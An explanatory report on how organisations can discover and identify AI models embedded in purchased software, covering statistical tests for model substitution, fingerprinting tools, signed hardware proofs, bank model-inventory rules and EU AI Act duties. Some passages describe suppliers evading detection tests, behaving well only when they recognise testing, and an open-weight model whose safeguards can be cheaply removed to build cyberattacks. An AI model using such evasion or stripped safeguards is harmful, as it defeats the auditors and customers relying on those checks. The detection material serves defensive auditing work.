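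The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. They also worry about hacking. A recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks without human help, and removing most of its safeguards would cost an estimated $4,400. But that danger comes from attackers who download the model, which they could do even if no American company used it.

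#### Would removal take years?

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the report's warning that removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The warning is based largely on a comparison with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. On AI specifically, the chairmen write in their foreword that replacing models derived from Chinese ones "can take months of work."

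DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. But DoorDash already knew where those models were. Removal across the whole economy could take years if companies first had to find renamed models inside products they had bought, as military contractors had to do with Claude.

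#### Why companies use them

The companies have ordinary commercial reasons for choosing these models. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the chairmen, in a July letter to DoorDash, recognized that Chinese open-weight models can perform competitively, cost less and allow more customization. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

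A downloaded model also gives its user more control than a hosted one. Alibaba can't switch off or alter the copy of Qwen that Airbnb already has, though it could change the terms for newer versions.

Anysphere told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk." It has not made a decision or set a timetable, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*.

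The chairmen want an AI bill of materials that would let buyers trace the models behind a product. Anysphere could easily have filled one in, but a buyer would have had to trust the entry or find a way to test it.

### Testing a product against a reference copy

The quickest test is to ask the product which model it uses, but the answer is weak evidence. The supplier can instruct the model to give a brand name, and a model trained on another model's answers may give that model's name.

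A better method is to compare how the models answer. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Two models will tend to give different mixtures of answers, even if any single answer could have come from either.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) applies a standard statistical method, the two-sample test, to this problem. It focuses mainly on suppliers that host open-weight models and might alter them without telling customers. For example, a supplier can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its parameters less precisely. Replacing the advertised model with a different one is called model substitution.

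The test needs a reference copy, which for an open-weight model the tester can run from the published parameters. Suppose an auditor sends the prompt "Name an animal with three letters" three times to the reference copy and three times to the product:

- The reference copy answers cat, cat and cow.
- The product answers dog, dog and cow.

The auditor then measures how far apart the two sets are. One way is to count the positions at which two answers have different letters. "Cat" and "dog" differ in three positions, and "cow" differs from each of them in two.

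The average difference is 1.33 between two answers from the reference copy and also 1.33 between two answers from the product. Between one answer from each, it is 2.22. The auditor doubles the difference between the sets and subtracts the differences within them:

2 × 2.22 − 1.33 − 1.33 = 1.78

The result estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gao and colleagues define as the squared distance between the average features of the two sets. In this example, a feature is the presence of a particular letter in a particular position. If both sets came from the same model, answers from different sets would on average differ no more than answers from the same set, and with enough answers the estimate would be close to zero.

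With so few answers, 1.78 could be a coincidence. To check, the auditor pools all six answers and divides them into two groups of three in every possible way, calculating the distance each time. Four of the 20 ways give 1.78, and the others give less. If the product and the reference copy were the same model, the auditor would see a distance this large about 20% of the time. Most statisticians would want that figure below 5% before concluding that the models differ.

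In practice, the auditor would use many prompts and longer answers, and would compare only answers to the same prompt. A computer would try perhaps a thousand random ways to divide the pile, because there would be too many to try them all.

The measure of difference also affects how many answers the auditor needs. Counting differing characters makes use of answers that are merely similar. Counting only exact matches would take a huge number of answers, because two long answers from the same model will almost never match exactly.

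### What the tests have found

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (network addresses) where commercial suppliers offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. At 11 of them, the answers differed from those produced with Meta's published parameters. When the researchers altered models themselves, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, using an average of ten answers per prompt, so some of the 20 endpoints that passed may also have been altered. The suppliers behind the other 11 were not necessarily cheating, because the test shows only that the answers differ, and a faulty setting could be the cause.

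The test requires a candidate model. An auditor who has no candidate can use a fingerprinting tool, which compares the product's answers with those of many known models. Pasquini and colleagues (2025) built one called LLMmap, which sends a product specially chosen questions and classifies the replies. It distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using as few as eight questions. An auditor would have to add newer models before using it today.

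Suppliers that want to hide a substitution are harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) tested several detection methods against suppliers that used quantized models, substituted the model for only some requests, or tried to evade benchmark tests. Methods that used only the answers' text had trouble detecting subtle changes. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word gave stronger evidence, but many suppliers don't reveal them.

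A newer method, the rank-based uniformity test, needs those probabilities only from the reference copy. Zhu and colleagues published it in 2025, and *DiFR* (2025) summarizes it. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the product and typically 100 from the reference copy, then ranks the product's answer among the others by its probability under the reference copy. If the models are the same, the product's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over 200 prompts, about 20 answers should fall in each tenth. If 60 fell in the lowest tenth, the product would very probably be running something else. Asking each question only once also looks more like ordinary use, which should make it harder for a supplier to recognize the test and behave well during it.

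A stricter check requires the supplier to share the seed, which is the starting value for generating the random numbers used to choose the model's words. The auditor can then repeat a request on the reference copy and expect nearly the same words, rather than just a similar mixture of answers. The match may not be perfect, because different computers round numbers slightly differently.

### Where the tests fail

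Suppose the insurer's call-centre vendor says its call summarizer runs on a particular open-weight model. The auditor stages fifty phone calls, collects the summaries and gives the same conversations to a reference copy of that model. The two sets of summaries differ greatly, possibly only because the vendor's software adds hidden instructions, such as "Write three lines and leave out names." For a fair comparison, the auditor would need those instructions and preferably the vendor's other settings. LLMmap was designed to work despite unknown instructions, but it relies on sending the model specific questions, and a caller can't easily make a summarizer answer them.

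If the vendor had named a model whose parameters aren't public, the auditor would have no reference copy to run. The auditor could query the developer's own service instead, but the developer might change the model before the auditor had collected both sets of answers.

#### Further training

A two-sample test would probably have distinguished Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. Cursor's additional training changed the model's benchmark results, and presumably its answers too. The test result would have been correct, but someone who wanted to know whether Composer 2 was Chinese in origin could have wrongly concluded that it was not. A tool that looks for the closest known model might have pointed to Kimi, although that resemblance is likely to weaken as a company trains the model further.

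#### Mixtures of models

A product may also use several models. Suppose a supplier sends 90% of requests to the advertised model and 10% to a cheaper one, chosen at random. The average features of the product's answers then move only a tenth of the way towards the cheaper model. Because the MMD is a squared distance, it falls to a hundredth of what it would be if the supplier had replaced the model completely:

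0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The auditor would need roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect this. If the supplier instead sends only long documents to the cheaper model, a test with short prompts will never detect it.

#### Output that nobody outside sees

Many embedded models produce very little text, or none that leaves the company. The insurer's mail classifier picks one of three categories, and the customer sees only a clerk's reply. Even the insurer's auditor, who can see the categories, would learn little from them about which model is in use, since any two good models will sort most emails the same way. If two models agree on 98% of emails, a test with 100 emails would produce about two disagreements.

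The redactor outputs a claim file with the names removed, which gives an outsider almost nothing to compare. For any of these components, the auditor also has to know that a model is present before testing which one it is.

### Contracts and signed proof

To cover what these tests can't, a contract can require the supplier to name the base model of any model it has trained further, list every model that may handle a request, and give notice before changing one. Unlike an answer to a questionnaire, these terms continue to apply after the supplier signs them.

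The Cursor case shows why the customer needs its own clause. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the Kimi name under the model's licence, according to a user who quoted it on Cursor's forum in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have met the requirement at first. But the licence is an agreement with Moonshot, which publicly welcomed Cursor's use of Kimi, and a separate commercial agreement may have set different terms, so a customer who wanted to know about Kimi could not rely on Moonshot to insist on the label.

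A contract still depends on the supplier's honesty and knowledge. The call-centre vendor could name one model in good faith while a company it rents from serves another. A two-sample test could give the insurer a reason to ask again, but it would seldom prove a breach, because the supplier could attribute the difference in outputs to a hidden instruction or a change of settings.

A customer can use signed proof to check which model is running without comparing answers. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the computer's operator can't easily read or alter. When a supplier loads a model there, the processor can compute hashes of the model file and the program running it, and sign both with a key built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. Cai and colleagues considered this a promising way to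 prove which model ran, but noted that it can slow the service and that suppliers would have to adopt it.

The proof would identify a file but not its history. Further training changes a model's parameters and therefore its hash, so a signed proof from Cursor in March could have shown that it was running Composer 2 without revealing any connection to Kimi. The customer would also need to get the expected hash from someone it trusts, because a supplier could otherwise publish the hash of whatever model it was running.

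Signed proof also has to reach the program that uses the answer. The insurer's gateway can switch the letter tool to a second supplier, so the proof from the first might cover only some of the letters. The insurer would have to attach each proof to its answer and program the letter tool to reject any answer without one.

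## Bank model inventories and the EU AI Act

A contract clause or a signed proof covers one product at a time, so an organisation that wants to know about all its models needs an inventory. Banks have kept inventories for longer than most organisations. US supervisors gave banks detailed guidance in 2011, when their models were mostly formulas for estimating loan losses or valuing investments.

### What US supervisors asked banks to record

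The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance together. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted nearly the same text in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets.

Under the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, each part of a bank may keep its own list of models, but one named party should maintain an inventory for the whole bank. That inventory should include models in development and recently retired models. Each entry describes the model's purpose, its actual or expected use and any restrictions. It can also list the inputs and their sources, the outputs, and any components, which may be other models. Other items include whether the model works properly, who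 is responsible for it, when it last changed, and when the bank last validated it by checking that it performs as intended and suits its purpose.

The items on inputs and components could reveal an embedded language model. Suppose a bank's loan model uses each applicant's monthly income, which a language model reads from scanned payslips. An entry that lists only "monthly income" would not show that a language model is involved. If the entry also names the source of that figure, anyone investigating odd loan decisions can find the language model.

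The definition of a model is harder to apply. The supervisors defined it as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A language model that gives each payment a fraud score fits this definition, but one that writes a three-line summary of a phone call probably doesn't, because its output is text, even though it computes that text from probabilities. In a footnote, the supervisors add that more qualitative approaches also need rigorous controls, but they don't mention putting them in the inventory.

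The guidance covers models from suppliers. A bank should get evidence from the vendor about the model's design, test results and limitations. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the bank can vary the inputs to see how the outputs change, or compare the outputs with another model's. It should also have a plan for losing the vendor's model. The Pentagon's leaders apparently had no such plan for Claude. These steps work well when a bank knowingly buys a model, but the bank is less likely to start them when a call-centre vendor switches on AI summaries in software it has used for years.

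Under the guidance, the bank's model owners should promptly identify new or changed models, and its internal auditors should assess whether the inventory is accurate and complete. The guidance doesn't include a method for measuring completeness. Auditors could search the bank's software, as the insurer's auditor did, or compare the inventory with another list.

Banks already have a suitable second list, their inventory of suppliers. The supervisors' *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* describes a complete inventory of suppliers as part of sound risk management. In 2017 the OCC told its examiners to obtain that inventory when they reviewed how a bank manages suppliers. An examiner could pick twenty suppliers from it, ask which of their products contain AI, and check how many of those products appear in the model inventory.

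The company that provides the model often supplies the bank's vendor rather than the bank. In May 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) asked regulators to clarify that banks don't have to manage such "Nth-Parties" directly. The request is reasonable, because a bank has no contract with these companies and little influence over them. But a bank can still ask its vendor to identify them.

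### The broader British definition

In the UK, the Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. It starts from much the same definition of a model as the American guidance but allows the output to be "quantitative or qualitative". A call summary could therefore count as a model's output, at least if staff use it to make business decisions.

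The Bank of England applies the principles to both a bank's own models and those it buys, whatever technology they use. *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) SS1/23*, a blog post by the industry trade body UK Finance, notes that this includes models embedded in other companies' software, such as fraud-prevention tools. It warns that a bank may have thousands of models beyond the well-known ones.

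British inventories should also compare each model's intended use with its actual use. This field would be valuable for a summarizer. A bank might introduce one to save its staff typing and find a year later that staff settle complaints from the summary without listening to the call.

Each model has a named owner who is accountable for recording it and keeping the entry up to date. Banks must assess themselves against the principles at least once a year and show the results to their boards. They don't routinely send these assessments to the regulator but must be able to produce them on request. The assessments give the bank's own view of its inventory, so a supervisor would still need an independent search to check the inventory's coverage.

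### The 2026 revision in the United States

On 17 April 2026 the three American supervisors replaced SR 11-7. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model more narrowly. A model must now be a *complex* quantitative method, which rules out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI remain covered.

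The guidance can therefore cover one program but not another that does the same job. For example, it applies when a bank scores suspicious payments with an older machine-learning model. It probably stops applying if the bank replaces that model with a language model that writes out a score, even though the new model may be harder to check.

The supervisors also weakened the advice on inventories. In 2011 they wrote that banks should maintain an inventory. In 2026 they called this "common industry practice", wrote that an effective inventory has enough information to understand the risks, and left out the old list of suggested contents. They also dropped the instruction that internal auditors assess whether the inventory is complete. The supervisors consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticize a bank merely for not following it.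 They can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

Generative AI still falls under the general supervisory expectations for risk management and governance, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. But these don't tell a bank what to record about a summarizer. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers have to sort out many of the issues themselves. In its bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the supervisors planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

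By early summer, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks about AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches in routine examinations, according to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine* (2026). Unnamed sources quoted in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* said the regulators were trying to understand how banks used AI and were not yet prescriptive.

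In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new term for AI, following a presidential order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is for, who can use it, what data it can access and what actions it can take, and may then link these limits to an owner and to the system's origin in its inventory. These steps are optional because the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

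The framework is more useful for embedded models than the older guidance in one respect, because the OCC suggests judging risk by the possible consequences rather than the sophistication of the technology. A simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. To apply this test, an examiner needs to know what each component can do, and can't learn that from its name or its definition as a "model".

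State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations in September. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) tells banks to prepare for the "deceptively simple question" of where they are using AI. A bank that still keeps its inventory by the 2011 definition might carefully list its credit models but omit the summarizer in its call centre.

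### What the EU AI Act takes for granted

A company can't carry out several of the EU AI Act's duties without knowing where its AI is, although the Act doesn't require every company that uses AI to keep an inventory. The Act calls a company that uses AI a deployer, and one that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name a provider.

Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. The invented insurer handles car and home claims, so its six models probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

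The duties for systems on this list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The table shows the main duties that depend on knowing about a system.

| Duty | What somebody has to know first | Applies from |
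|---|---|---|
| Not using AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons | Whether purchased software has this feature | 2 February 2025 |
| Designing systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious (provider) | Which products talk to people | 2 August 2026 |
| Classifying a system's risk (mainly the provider) | What the system decides or helps to decide | 2 December 2027 |
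| Assigning trained people with the authority to oversee a high-risk system | Which staff use its output | 2 December 2027 |
| Keeping its logs for at least six months, if the deployer controls them | Where the logs are | 2 December 2027 |
| Telling people that it helps make decisions about them | Which decisions it influences | 2 December 2027 |
| Reporting serious incidents | That the system was involved | 2 December 2027 |

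The ban on inferring workers' emotions already matters for embedded features. If an update to call-centre software began rating clerks' moods from their voices, the company could break the law without any manager having chosen the feature. The ban does not cover the electricity company's help desk, which detects anger in customers' written messages, because it applies only to workplaces and schools and the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, such as a voice or a face.

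Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to give technical information to companies that build those models into their products, with an exception for many open-source models. The information helps a software vendor understand what it is selling, but the vendor's customers have no equivalent right to it.

### A recruiter's software update

Suppose a recruitment agency in Rotterdam stores job applications in software it bought. In October 2026 an update adds a language model that compares each CV with the job advertisement and puts the best matches at the top. The vendor calls this "smart sorting" in the release notes and turns it on by default. The recruiters notice only that the lists have become more useful.

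The update has probably turned a filing system into a high-risk one under the Act, whose list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A provider can argue that a system is exempt because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. This exception is not available if the system profiles people, for example by automatically assessing how well they would perform at work, as a system that ranks CVs very likely does.

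The software vendor is the provider, so it is responsible for classifying the system. If the vendor had instead added a general writing assistant, and a recruiter had set it up to rank CVs, the agency could have become the provider and taken on that role's heavier duties.

Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet, and to work out whether they ever will, the agency needs to know when a system went on the market and when it changed. Under the Act's transitional rules, a system on the market before the duties begin is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the vendor replaces the language model in 2028, lawyers could disagree about whether that is a significant change, but the agency won't know to ask them unless it noticed the replacement.

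The transparency duty that began in August doesn't help the applicants, who never interact with the model. EU data protection law may help them, because it restricts decisions with significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's top court ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a ranking if the recruiters never look below the first page.

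#### What goes wrong when nobody knows

By March 2027 the agency has used the new ranking to fill 40 vacancies, each with 120 applicants. Its recruiters have read the top 15 applications for each vacancy, or 600 of 4,800 in total. Before the update, they read only the earliest applications to arrive. Now suppose the model tends to rank people who took a year away from work near the bottom.

Nobody at the agency is responsible for the ranking. The IT contractor who installed the update didn't choose the feature, and the head of recruitment doesn't know it exists. When a rejected applicant asks how the agency selected candidates, the head of recruitment says in good faith that a person reads the applications.

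If a model has no owner, nobody assesses its risk. Someone could test it in an afternoon by submitting the same CV with and without a year's gap and comparing the positions, but they would first have to know the model was there.

Ordinary business figures won't reveal the problem either, because the top 15 usually include enough good candidates for the agency to fill its vacancies and keep its clients happy. Detecting it would require monitoring the people near the bottom, but nobody has a reason to count them until they know that a model put them there. Similarly, AI developers can monitor the agents they run internally only if they know about them.

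Then the vendor discovers the fault, withdraws the model and emails its contact at the agency, who left in January. Even if somebody reads the message, the agency can't tell which of the past year's vacancies used the ranking unless it recorded when the feature arrived. Withdrawing the model protects only later applicants, but with that date the agency could go back to the 4,200 unread applications and contact people who deserved an interview.

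If the high-risk duties applied, the agency would also have to consider whether this was a serious incident, which includes a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. It would have to inform the vendor and the authorities. The vendor normally has up to 15 days to report such an incident after learning of it, but that period doesn't start if nobody connects the rejections with the software.

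With an inventory entry, someone would have read the vendor's warning and known which vacancies to check. The entry wouldn't have corrected the ranking, and somebody would still have had to run the test on the two CVs. A badly kept inventory might also have listed the software as "applicant database, no AI".

### The case against mandatory inventories

The most obvious objection is the staff time required. If a large bank has 3,000 purchased products and spends half an hour a year checking each one for new AI features, the checks take 1,500 hours, or most of one person's working year. The work also grows as vendors add features. Small firms can't spread the cost over as many customers, which is one reason to set a size threshold like the $30 billion in the American guidance.

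Most of the expense of managing a bank's models probably comes after they are listed, when staff have to validate and document each one. A regulator can require a short entry for every model and reserve the expensive work for the important ones. Both the British and the revised American guidance require less work for lower-risk models. Under the American guidance, a bank may do little more with an immaterial model than identify it and watch for changes in its use. But the bank has to find a model before it can decide that the model is immaterial, so risk tiers can reduce the cost of validation much more than the cost of searching.

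A second objection is that a legal requirement encourages box-ticking. Staff may fill in the fields once a year without looking at the software, and a board that sees a long, tidy list may believe everything is under control. US federal agencies have been legally required to list their AI for years, and auditors still found missing systems. If an entry also triggers months of validation, the owner of a borderline tool has an incentive to decide that it isn't a model.

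This is the strongest argument against a mandate that requires only a complete form. An auditor could instead check the list against a random sample of products, which would at least give the board an estimate of the list's coverage. Owners would also be more willing to report their tools if a first entry committed them only to answering questions.

An inventory could also help attackers, because a single file might show which server runs the model gateway, which programs can read medical reports and which supplier to impersonate. That is a good reason to keep passwords and keys out of the inventory and limit who can read it. A regulator can inspect the list without publishing it. The attackers in the Drift and LiteLLM incidents succeeded without their victims' inventories, and the victims needed to know quickly what they had connected.

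#### Sending every request through a gateway

An organisation could spend less on lists and more on controls, for example by blocking direct connections to model suppliers so that every program has to send its requests through the organisation's own gateway. The gateway's log then becomes an inventory that updates automatically. Developers have to register to use a model, which is a much better incentive than an annual reminder to fill in a form.

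At the invented insurer, the gateway could cover the mail classifier, the invoice reader and the letter tool. It would miss the redactor, whose model runs on the insurer's own server, and the call summarizer, whose vendor sends the requests. The claims handler's laptop could also bypass it at home unless the insurer controlled the laptop's connections there. Covering three of the six would be a substantial gain for one measure, but somebody would still have to add each program's purpose and owner to the log. The gateway would also be an attractive target, as the LiteLLM attacks showed.

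#### Controlling the data instead

The other option is to restrict what each program can read or change, whether or not it contains a model. This works even on components that nobody has identified. If the insurer let the morning script read only subject lines, the script couldn't send injured drivers' medical reports to a model supplier, even if the auditor never learned what the script did. Narrower permissions would also have limited the Drift thefts.

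Data controls can fail unnoticed, as Copilot's did, so they need regular tests. They are also of little use to the recruitment agency, whose software has to read the CVs to store and display them. The language model therefore needed no new permission to start ranking the CVs, and the only visible change was the order of the names.
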